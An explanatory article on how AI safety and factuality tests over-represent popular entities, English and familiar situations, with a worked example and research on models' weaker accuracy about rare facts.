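# Popularity-skewed test sets and inflated confidence in AI safety evaluations

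## What is a popularity-skewed safety test?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does something harmful, false or otherwise unacceptable. Developers, researchers or regulators give the system a limited number of cases, count the failures, and draw a conclusion about the far larger number of cases it will handle in use. The test is popularity-skewed when well-known people and places, widely spoken languages or familiar situations make up a larger share of the test than of actual use. Popularity here means how often an entity, language or situation appears in some record of attention or use, such as page views, training text or user queries.

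Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, often fail more on rare cases than on common ones. When they do, a test skewed toward common cases makes a model look more reliable than it is.

### What a safety evaluation measures

The simplest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are public collections of harmful requests. An evaluator sends each request to the model and records whether the model refuses or helps. Developers also build their own sets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model, describes one such test. OpenAI used prompts that other AI models had written to get past the defences of earlier GPT models, and reported the share that the new model refused.

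In a red-team exercise, people or automated attackers search for inputs that make the system fail, adjusting their approach based on its answers instead of working from a fixed list. In OpenAI's version, the attackers get a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The result is good evidence of how hard the model is to break, but very weak evidence of how often it fails an ordinary user.

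A factuality test is a set of questions with known answers, scored by how many the model gets right, gets wrong or declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes such a test alongside tests with harmful requests and red-teaming. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor on questions it had to answer without looking anything up, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

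Most of these tests measure a failure rate, which is the share of cases on which the system gives an unacceptable response. The grader is the person or model that decides what counts as unacceptable.

A wrong answer can be a safety failure because people act on the answers they get. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of AI systems that cited non-existent precedents in legal briefs, invented a reduced fare for bereaved passengers and contributed to medical misdiagnoses. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Errors on rare subjects are harder to catch, because someone who asks about an obscure disease or a local by-law usually cannot check the reply. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely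 mentioned facts, reports that users often accept wrong answers in specialised fields because the models write in the tone of an expert.

Still, many factual errors are harmless, such as naming the wrong director for a forgotten film. Results on films and rivers bear on safety only indirectly, to the extent that models make similar errors on questions about drugs or statutes.

### From tested cases to untested ones

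Nobody can try every request that users will make, so every safety evaluation is an inference from a sample. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, this inference requires enough test items to tell a real difference from chance, and the items must represent the conditions of use. Good behaviour on them must also carry over to other wordings and lines of attack, so that a pass reflects more than a learned reaction to familiar phrases.

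That last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because a test only samples a model's behavior even on the cases it includes. In an example from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request from SORRY-Bench but did not behave consistently on related versions of it. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, but evaluators often collect only one response per prompt, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

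A popularity-skewed test fails to represent the conditions of use. The target distribution is the mix of cases the evaluators want to make a claim about, and the test distribution is the mix their test contains. Kaur points out that a test without a single failure puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the target distribution unless something links the two mixes, such as an assumption that they are similar. In an extreme case, all the failures might occur in cases that come up constantly in use but hardly appear in the test.

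Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. A list of harmful requests should differ from everyday chat, and Kaur grants that it could still be close to what real attackers type, for which no large public record seems to exist. The comparison therefore shows that these benchmarks are not samples of ordinary use, but not how well they represent misuse.

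Evaluators also have to choose the target distribution. It could be last month's traffic on one product, or the questions that nurses in one country will ask next year, and the same test can suit one of these and badly misrepresent the other. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) urges evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction helps, but evaluators have to be careful about what "similar" means. If a benchmark consists mostly of questions about famous people, the universe of similar questions does too.

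Evaluators draw test cases from a list or other source, which statisticians call the sampling frame, and anything missing from it cannot enter the test. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) built a factuality test about rivers, natural disasters and car models, starting from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. Wikidata held 426,449 rivers. Of these, 40,914 had a page in the English Wikipedia, and 17,783 had a page that was more than a stub. The researchers drew only from this last group, which excluded about 96% of the rivers in the database, because they needed a proper article to check the model's answers against. They acknowledge that this tilted the collection slightly towards popular items.

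People ask chatbots about things that Wikipedia leaves out, even if perhaps nobody asks about most of those rivers. *WildHallucinations* (2024) took its names from real chatbot conversations, and only a fraction of them had a Wikipedia page. It used web searches for evidence instead, which let it include names that Wikipedia lacks, but it still had to drop those for which the search found no usable page.

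### Head, torso and tail

To say that a test has too many popular cases, we have to measure popularity. This is usually done with a popularity proxy, an existing count that stands in for popularity. For entities, researchers mostly use yearly Wikipedia page views.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted entities into three tiers by popularity for *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of some 18,000 questions. They ranked the entities of each type from most to least popular and added up the popularity scores from the top. The entities that account for the first third of the total form the head, those that account for the next third form the torso, and the rest form the tail. By votes on the film database IMDb, the head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million, which is more than 99.9% of all titles.

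Braslavski and colleagues applied the same rule to page views in 2024. Eighty-one rivers, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze, accounted for a third of all views of river pages. The Grand River in Michigan fell in the torso, and the Pequonnock River and the River Yare fell in the tail.

Under this rule, the tail receives a third of all attention, spread thinly over a huge number of entities, and users encounter it often. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a study of a chatbot built for open-ended conversation, found that in a third of conversations, users brought up at least one entity whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 8,000 views.

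The choice of proxy, including whose page views are counted, can move an entity from one tier to another. Braslavski and colleagues measured the correlation between English and Chinese page views for the same entities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake in the head for Chinese readers may well be in the tail for English readers.

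A popularity tier is one example of a stratum (plural strata), a group of cases that evaluators define in advance. A language can be a stratum too, and so can a type of situation. These correspond to the forms that popularity skew takes:

- **Entities.** The test asks mostly about well-known people, places, works or diseases. Badhe and colleagues trace this partly to where the questions come from: benchmark builders often take them from standardised exams and Wikipedia-based trivia.
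- **Languages.** The test is mostly or wholly in English. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the researchers describe the routine procedure as giving the model one standard harmful request, in English, and measuring whether it refuses.
- **Situations.** The test covers the familiar kinds of user, task and setting. A single blunt request is easy to write down and score. A conversation in which no one message reveals the danger takes more effort to construct, though OpenAI does test for some of these in cases of self-harm and violence.

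The forms overlap, and a case can be rare solely because of how it combines them. Tests may include nothing like a question about a common medicine, asked in a minority language by someone caring for a patient with an unusual condition, even if they cover each of those elements separately. Situations are also the hardest to rank by popularity, because nobody publishes page views for them.

Tests can also be skewed towards difficult requests. OpenAI built one of its evaluations around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test overstates how often the model fails in everyday use. It may still be skewed towards what is popular in other ways, for example if every request is in English.

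### An invented example

Suppose an assistant's real use is 60% head cases, 25% torso cases and 15% tail cases. (Evaluators can set the boundaries between these tiers wherever they like, provided they know what share of use falls in each.) The assistant fails on 1% of head cases, 3% of torso cases and 12% of tail cases. Its evaluators, who do not know these failure rates, build a 2,000-item test with 90% of the items from the head, 8% from the torso and 2% from the tail.

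| Tier | Failure rate | Requests per 10,000 in real use | Failures among them | Items in the test | Expected failures in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Torso | 3% | 2,500 | 75 | 160 | 4.8 |
| Tail | 12% | 1,500 | 180 | 40 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 315 | 2,000 | 27.6 |

In real use, the assistant fails on 315 of every 10,000 requests, or 3.15%. The evaluators should expect about 27.6 failures on the 2,000 test items, or 1.38%. The true rate is about 2.3 times as high as the one they will probably report. If their 2,000 items had followed the mix of real use, they would have expected 63 failures.

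The gap arises because the test's mix of cases differs from real use and the assistant's failure rate differs between tiers. If the assistant failed on 3% of cases in every tier, any mix would give 3%. If it did better on rare cases than on common ones, the same skew would make it look worse than it is. The individual items are sound, and a bigger test would not help. A test of 20,000 items in the same proportions would give about 276 failures, which is again 1.38%, and the confidence interval would only narrow around the wrong number.

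Developers who use the skewed test to decide what to fix would also choose the wrong repair. In real use, the tail accounts for 15% of requests and 57% of failures. Halving the failure rate on head cases would cut the expected test result by about a third, from 1.38% to 0.93%, but would lower the true failure rate only from 3.15% to 2.85%. Halving the failure rate on tail cases instead would lower the true rate to 2.25%, but the expected test result only to 1.26%.

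A breakdown by tier would reveal the problem, and evaluators who know each tier's share of real use could then correct the total by weighting the tiers by those shares. Badhe and colleagues note that the standard leaderboards rarely publish such breakdowns. The breakdown in this example would still be rough, because the test has only 40 tail items.

The example also assumes that the test items are new to the model and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real tests can violate both assumptions, whatever their mix of cases. Bengio and colleagues define data contamination as the inclusion of benchmark questions in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Grader error inflates the score when the grader accepts failures, and even a good grader can make such errors. Sun and colleagues checked 840 of their automatic grader's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98% of them. The 2% disagreement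 rate is twice the failure rate on head cases in the example.

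## How do test sets come to favour common cases?

The evaluators in the invented example took 90% of their items from common cases, which nobody trying to measure a failure rate would do on purpose. In practice, skew builds up through decisions that are individually reasonable. Test builders take questions that already exist, keep the ones whose answers they can check, and ask a model to write more. Most of the evidence of this skew comes from benchmarks of knowledge and skill, but people who build safety tests face many of the same choices.

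### Taking what is available

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts make the final selection. One expert per paper then coded it with a fixed questionnaire, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories. On 46 papers that two people coded separately, the agreement score averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, so the review's percentages are approximate.

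The review defines convenience sampling as taking test items from readily accessible datasets. It reports that 27.0% of the benchmarks did this and that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Both figures are inconsistent within the paper. The results section adds the 27.0% to another 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would bring the total to 39.3%, and it applies the 17.1% to random sampling alone. Random selection was uncommon on any of these readings.

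Convenience sampling copies whatever mix of cases its source has, so it favours common cases only if the source does. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger ones. Random selection also copies its source, so a random draw from a list of famous people still yields famous people.

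The review covers conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish on their own. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covers concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. The review is good evidence about the field's habits, but it does not show how common those habits are in safety tests.

### Needing a known answer

A factuality test needs an answer key, and well-documented subjects have better ones. The river dataset in the previous section lost about 96% of its candidates this way. Braslavski and colleagues applied the same steps to natural disasters and car models, with much smaller losses:

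| | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in Wikidata | 426,449 | 6,948 | 12,917 |
| With an English Wikipedia page | 40,914 | 3,706 | 7,347 |
| With a page that is more than a stub | 17,783 | 3,413 | 6,445 |
| Share remaining | 4.2% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

The researchers suspect that many of the river entries came in bulk from another database, so the 96% probably overstates the loss of rivers that anyone would ask about. The remaining entries are also uneven by region. Of the 3,706 disasters with an English page, Wikidata places only 88 in Africa, although it gives no location for 39% of the 3,706.

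Dataset builders can partly compensate by including more of the less popular entities. Braslavski and colleagues aimed to take 700 of every 1,000 entities from this tail, so famous rivers do not dominate their dataset. But the tail includes only rivers that have a proper article, so more obscure ones are still missing.

Answer keys also get worse as subjects get rarer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and audited the Wikidata questions in the three hardest. About 12% did not make clear which entity they meant. One asked when "Putnam" was founded, a name shared by more than one American place. When Li tried other kinds of fact about obscure entities, between 33% and 46% of the candidates failed a check against the web. Founding years passed about 95% of the time and company headquarters only 25%. These rates are rough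 because Li made only about 120 checks across all kinds of fact. The difference gives test builders a good reason to keep asking about founding years, which were the subject of every Wikidata question in Li's two hardest tiers before the audit.

Leaving bad questions in the tail can instead make models look worse than they are. When Li corrected wrong entries in the answer key, those questions moved from the hardest tier to the fifth, because models marked wrong on them had been right. Checking the tail properly takes work, so a builder short of time may leave the doubtful questions out.

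Requiring checkable answers can narrow a test even when its subjects are obscure. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, requires every question to have a single indisputable answer. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found that 117 of the questions ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced them all to one contributor. These questions improve the benchmark's coverage of the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, when coverage is counted by country. The set has 128 questions about Colombia and 234, or 5.41% of the total, about the rest of the Global South.

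SimpleQA has 117 questions about one kind of date in Colombia and few about anything else there. This is hardly a bias towards famous places. OpenAI chose the questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them, which probably pushed the set towards obscure subjects. Counting the rare entities in the set would not reveal the skew towards one kind of question.

A test of harmful requests needs no factual answer key, but the grader still has to recognise a dangerous reply. That is presumably easier for a well-known poison than for an obscure industrial chemical whose hazards the grader would have to look up, so these tests may also favour common cases.

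### Asking a model to write the questions

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of benchmarks included items generated by a language model. Generating items costs little, and it seems to get around the shortage of questions about rare things because the builder can ask the model for them.

Li used GPT-5 to generate questions. Each prompt specified a difficulty level, gave examples, and named a region and a subject area, which Li rotated to spread the questions out. About 82% of the questions landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt asked for.

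Li assigned the tiers by putting each question to six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and Li discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The models for the two easiest tiers have 0.5 billion and 7.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The strongest models are hundreds of times larger. GPT-5's questions included who designed the Sydney Opera House (tier 1) and who composed the *Enigma Variations* (tier 2).

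The 82% is an overall figure, and part of it may come from the requests themselves, because Li used GPT-5 mainly to fill the easier tiers. The figure also comes from a single model, which OpenAI has since replaced. The tiers measure how hard a question is for models, which is related to popularity but not the same.

Li's explanation is that a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. That must be true of the most obscure facts, but it does not explain why the questions were so easy. GPT-5 answered 43.9% of the sixth-tier questions when Li tested it on the finished set, so it could recall plenty of obscure facts. A model asked for an example may tend to produce a typical one, even when the prompt asks for something unusual.

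For the harder tiers, Li stopped using generated questions and sampled entities from outside sources, choosing Wikidata entries by page views and computer scientists by citation count. This produced obscure questions, but 259 of the 600 in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists.

### Exams, trivia and logs

Badhe and colleagues describe MMLU and BIG-bench, two widely used suites of test questions, as "heavily biased towards head knowledge". They point out that the questions come from exams and trivia, and they also say that empirical analysis shows the bias. The works they cite do not contain such an analysis for MMLU.

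*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers put some subjects in a category called "Other" because there were not thousands of free questions about them. This supports the survey's account of where the questions came from. But the researchers describe the questions by subject and level, and do not count how often the facts in them appear anywhere.

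The survey also cites two papers on data and evaluation. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages for training models. It estimated that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States, and it searched the text for exact copies of items from several benchmarks, though not from MMLU. Its results concern training data and whether test items have leaked into it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a test suite that classifies its tests by task, domain and language and lists what is missing, but does not classify them by how common their facts are.

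The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), for which annotators labelled 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people reading each one. They found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

That strong regional skew doesn't measure popularity, because a question about a minor point of American contract law counts as North American however few people have heard of it. The skew also varies by subject, since 68% of humanities questions needed such knowledge, compared with only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

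The survey's claim is still plausible. Exams test what textbooks cover, and the web repeats textbook material many times. Untrained workers got only 34.5% of MMLU questions right, where guessing would give 25%, but a fact that most people don't know can still be common in training text. For questions that name an entity, researchers could determine whether the claim holds by counting how often the entity appears in a training corpus. Braslavski and colleagues describe an earlier study that matched such counts to two other question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

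A test built from Wikipedia can also be narrow. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, took 78% of its items from content about North America. *ListQA* acknowledges that this region largely determines the overall score.

Drawing test questions from real requests, as Natural Questions did from a web search log, is only a partial remedy. A random sample from a product's log has the right mix for claims about that product's current users, but evaluators often want to make claims about other people. In a sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English, and they contrast this with an estimate that English accounts for 25.9% of internet users. A log also leaves out people who stopped using the system because it worked badly for them, and they may have been the ones with unusual requests.

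### Templates, translation and reuse

Builders who want many questions about rare entities often use templates, inserting names from a database into a fixed sentence such as "In what year was X founded?" Templates can cover thousands of entities, but only for properties that the database records, and usually in one wording. Clarifying template questions can also make them easier. Li added identifying details, such as a country or a year, to questions with ambiguous names, and about 30% of those meant for the hardest tier turned out to belong two tiers lower.

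Translating a test set adds languages but no new situations. According to Singh and colleagues, multilingual evaluations are often just machine translations of English benchmarks. MMLU's questions on US history and US law are still about the United States after translation into Yoruba. The choice of questions also affects how models compare. Across the 14 models in the study, rankings changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. A translated list of harmful requests would have the same weakness, because it would test how a model handles an American's request in Yoruba, which may not be what Yoruba speakers ask.

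Later benchmarks that reuse a dataset inherit the choices made in building it. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took items from existing ones, and that 7.7% took all their items from them. HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM, includes MMLU, Natural Questions and a set of medical exam questions, according to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025). *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) rates HELM as one of the better large benchmarks but traces many of its limitations to the datasets it includes.

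A practice question that a student copied from a free website in 2020 may count towards a model's score on MMLU, on HELM-lite and on a translated MMLU in dozens of languages. Because these tests are not independent, good results on all of them are weaker evidence than they appear. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep old questions, since claiming a record requires testing a model on the same questions as its competitors. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, that competition often puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns.

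### Disagreement about what is common

Correcting this skew requires a measure of popularity, and the available proxies give different results. English and Chinese page views for natural disasters barely correlate, perhaps because people mostly look up disasters that happened near them. A set of disasters balanced for English readers could therefore be badly unbalanced for Chinese readers.

Proxies can give different results within one language too. Braslavski and colleagues also compared page views with the number of edits to a page and the number of links leading to it. The closest match for cars was between edits and views in English, at 0.73, and for disasters it was between links and views, at 0.68. They conclude that the proxies are "not interchangeable", so an entity's tier depends partly on which count the builder chose.

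None of these counts directly measures what a model has seen in training. When Li systematically tested whether models recognised fellow researchers, two people with similar citation counts could get quite different results. This is one argument for Li's method of sorting questions into tiers by which models can answer them. The method suits Li's purpose of estimating how much a model knows, but it cannot show that models fail more often on rare subjects, because the tiers are defined by those failures. Testing that requires a measure of popularity independent of the models' answers, such as page views or counts in training text, even if it is imperfect.

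## How much worse do models do on rare entities?

Researchers who measure popularity independently of the models' answers find that nearly every model they test is less accurate on rare entities than on popular ones, though the size of the drop varies a lot. The share of GPT-5's claims that a grader could not confirm was about twice as high for rare rivers as for popular ones. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about rare entities than about popular ones, because it more often said it was unsure. So whether a skewed test makes a model look better than it is depends partly on whether the evaluators count wrong answers or missing ones.

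### The early studies

The experiments that established the pattern date from 2022 to 2024. The models they tested are out of date, but some of their designs are still the best available.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured popularity in the training text. They took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, picked out the main entity in each question and in its answer, and counted the training documents that mentioned both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are noisy. Of 300 documents checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer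 the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare things might be harder regardless of the training data. To test this, the researchers looked at how well people answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, perhaps partly because articles on obscure subjects are shorter.

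They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model had less training and was slightly worse overall, but that probably doesn't explain why accuracy dropped most on the questions that lost the most documents. The experiment is good evidence that repetition in the training text improves accuracy.

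When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't count how many documents mention an entity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, generated from templates and covering 16 kinds of fact. The strongest model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. A far smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so greater size helped very little on rare entities. Popularity made no clear difference to accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to, because a model can often guess the country from the name.

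Sun and colleagues told models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence, so the researchers could separate wrong answers from missing ones. The table gives their results for two models on Head-to-Tail. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model and tier | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
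| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

Both models lost more than half their accuracy between head and tail questions. But GPT-4 gave false answers less often on tail questions, so a test with too many head questions would have overstated its rate of false answers and understated Llama 2's. When GPT-4 did answer a tail question, it was wrong nearly half the time, so users had more reason to doubt its answers than the overall rate suggests.

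Unlike these comparisons, *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the same question about a popular entity and a rare one. It has some 283,000 pairs of multiple-choice questions and uses the number of relations an entity has in the database DBpedia as a proxy for popularity. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% on the popular entities to 85.8% on the rare ones, so its error rate more than doubled, from 6.1% to 14.2%. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 85.6% to 73.9%. Guessing alone gives about 25% accuracy on such questions, which probably makes the decline smaller than it would be with open questions.

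### More recent models

Braslavski and colleagues asked language models for a long answer about each of their 3,000 entities (rivers, natural disasters and car models). Another language model broke each answer into about 25 to 30 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of these claims that the evidence supports. The scores below are for English answers, checked against the entity's own Wikipedia page. The Llama and Qwen models are small, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

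| Model | Rivers (head / torso / tail) | Disasters (head / torso / tail) | Cars (head / torso / tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 / 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.35 |

Precision fell at every step for every model. In the tail, the small models scored between 43% and 60% of their head scores, while GPT-5 scored between 68% and 82% of its own. GPT-5's share of unsupported claims rose from 12% to 37% for disasters and from 23% to 37% for cars.

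The decline may be shallower for cars because the cars in the collection are better known. In 2024 the average car page had about 47,000 views and the average river page about 1,500. Tiers rank an entity only against others of its kind, so a tail car can be better known than a torso river.

The size of the decline also depends on the text the grader was given. The grader may mark a true claim as unsupported because a short page omits it. When the grader also received Wikipedia search results, GPT-5's river scores became 0.66 for the head and 0.53 for the tail, and the gap shrank from 24 points to 13. Most of that change came from the lower head score, probably because the extra text made the grader, a small model, less accurate. The decline is real, but its size is uncertain. River lengths can be checked without a grader. Compared with Wikidata, GPT-5's typical error (the root-mean-square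 error) was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though the tail rivers are generally shorter.

Li tested 201 models, including some newer than GPT-5, on the seven tiers of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. On the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%. On the seventh, the median score was about 8% and the best models scored 22% to 28%.

Part of this drop is built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which reference models could answer them. During the sorting, one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got every sixth-tier question right and every seventh-tier question wrong. Models trained on similar text will tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

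Li also compared the results with outside measures of popularity, which avoids the circularity. For 78 questions about entities with known English Wikipedia page views, the share of models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.77 with the logarithm of page views. For computer scientists, the correlation with citation counts was weaker, at about 0.58, and citations and a related index together explained only about a third of the variation.

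Evidence from fields where errors can hurt people is thinner. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even though the prompts included the relevant signs and symptoms. They add that models do well on common conditions but give no figure for these, so the size of the gap in medicine is unclear.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

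A language model learns by predicting text and adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch of errors. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected adjustment from any one fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. A date that appears on only two pages adjusts the parameters only twice, and later training on other text can undo the effect. When asked about that date, the model must still produce some next word, and training favours whatever is typical of similar cases. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

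Reasoning does little to close the gap. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so without access to documents it has to have stored the date. In Li's tests, letting a model think before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was greatest in the middle tiers and disappeared in the seventh.

Larger models can store more facts, including rarer ones. Among the open models in Li's study, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 16 points in the overall score, but the rise was about 30 points in the fourth tier, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. Scores in each tier follow an S-shaped curve, staying low until models reach a certain size, then climbing, then leveling off. The climb starts at a larger size for more obscure facts. This may reconcile two early findings that seem to conflict.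 Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts, while the PopQA paper found almost no improvement on its rarest questions, perhaps because those scores were still on the flat start of the curve.

Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line to estimate how large BLOOM would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They give the answer as a quintillion parameters in their analysis but a quadrillion in their introduction. An extrapolation that far beyond any existing model is weak evidence about what larger models will do.

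Accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in the training data, and only indirectly on how often the entity does. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, how often either appeared on its own no longer predicted accuracy. Li found something similar for well-known entities, those with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia. On average, 73% of models got their names right, but only 47% got their founding or opening years right. For obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, few of which mention the year it opened. A test about famous entities can therefore include rare facts, and sorting its questions by page views would not reveal them.

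### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model asked about a rare entity can mistakenly answer about a better-known one. One question in Head-to-Tail asks who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied this kind of error in models that they trained from scratch on artificial text. The text contained two kinds of statement, A and B, which shared most of their wording but had a different distinguishing detail and a different answer. The researchers included *m* examples of A for every *n* examples of B and varied the ratio *P* = *m*/*n* from 2 to 100. They then measured how often the model gave A's answer to a question about B, and divided this by how often it correctly gave A's answer to a question about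 A. The result, *R*, rose with the logarithm of the ratio:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c)

Here α and *P*c are constants fitted to the results. Increasing the ratio from 5:1 to 50:1 therefore raises *R* as much as increasing it from 10:1 to 100:1.

Later papers appear to disagree about how popularity affects false answers, but they refer to the popularity of different facts. Li summarises the law as a rate of false statements that increases with "knowledge popularity". Badhe and colleagues, who discuss training more generally, write that false statements become less common as a fact becomes more frequent. In the formula, *P* is the popularity of the dominant fact relative to its rival, and the errors occur on the rival. Models therefore get the rarer fact wrong more often as the common one becomes more common, which agrees with Badhe and colleagues. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated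 Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that errors increased with the imbalance between the popular and unpopular conditions. Neither result implies that models make more mistakes about popular facts.

If the law holds outside the laboratory, an entity's own page views only partly indicate the risk of error. An obscure river with an unusual name may be safer to ask about than a better-known one that shares its name with a famous river. Braslavski and colleagues note that English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers.

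The experiments also showed, surprisingly, that larger models overshadowed more. This does not contradict the evidence that larger models know more rare facts, because *R* measures one kind of confusion between paired statements in a small artificial dataset, not how many rare facts a model learns from the web.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

Errors on rare entities would do less harm if models were less confident in those answers and told the user so. There is some evidence that they are less confident. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4o how uncertain it was, and its average rating rose from 14.2 for popular entities to 31.0 for rare ones. For open models, they calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and this also rose in every model they tested. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models generally assigned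 lower probabilities to the names of rare entities. This shows only that the names were unfamiliar, which is a poor measure of whether a model knows facts about the entities.

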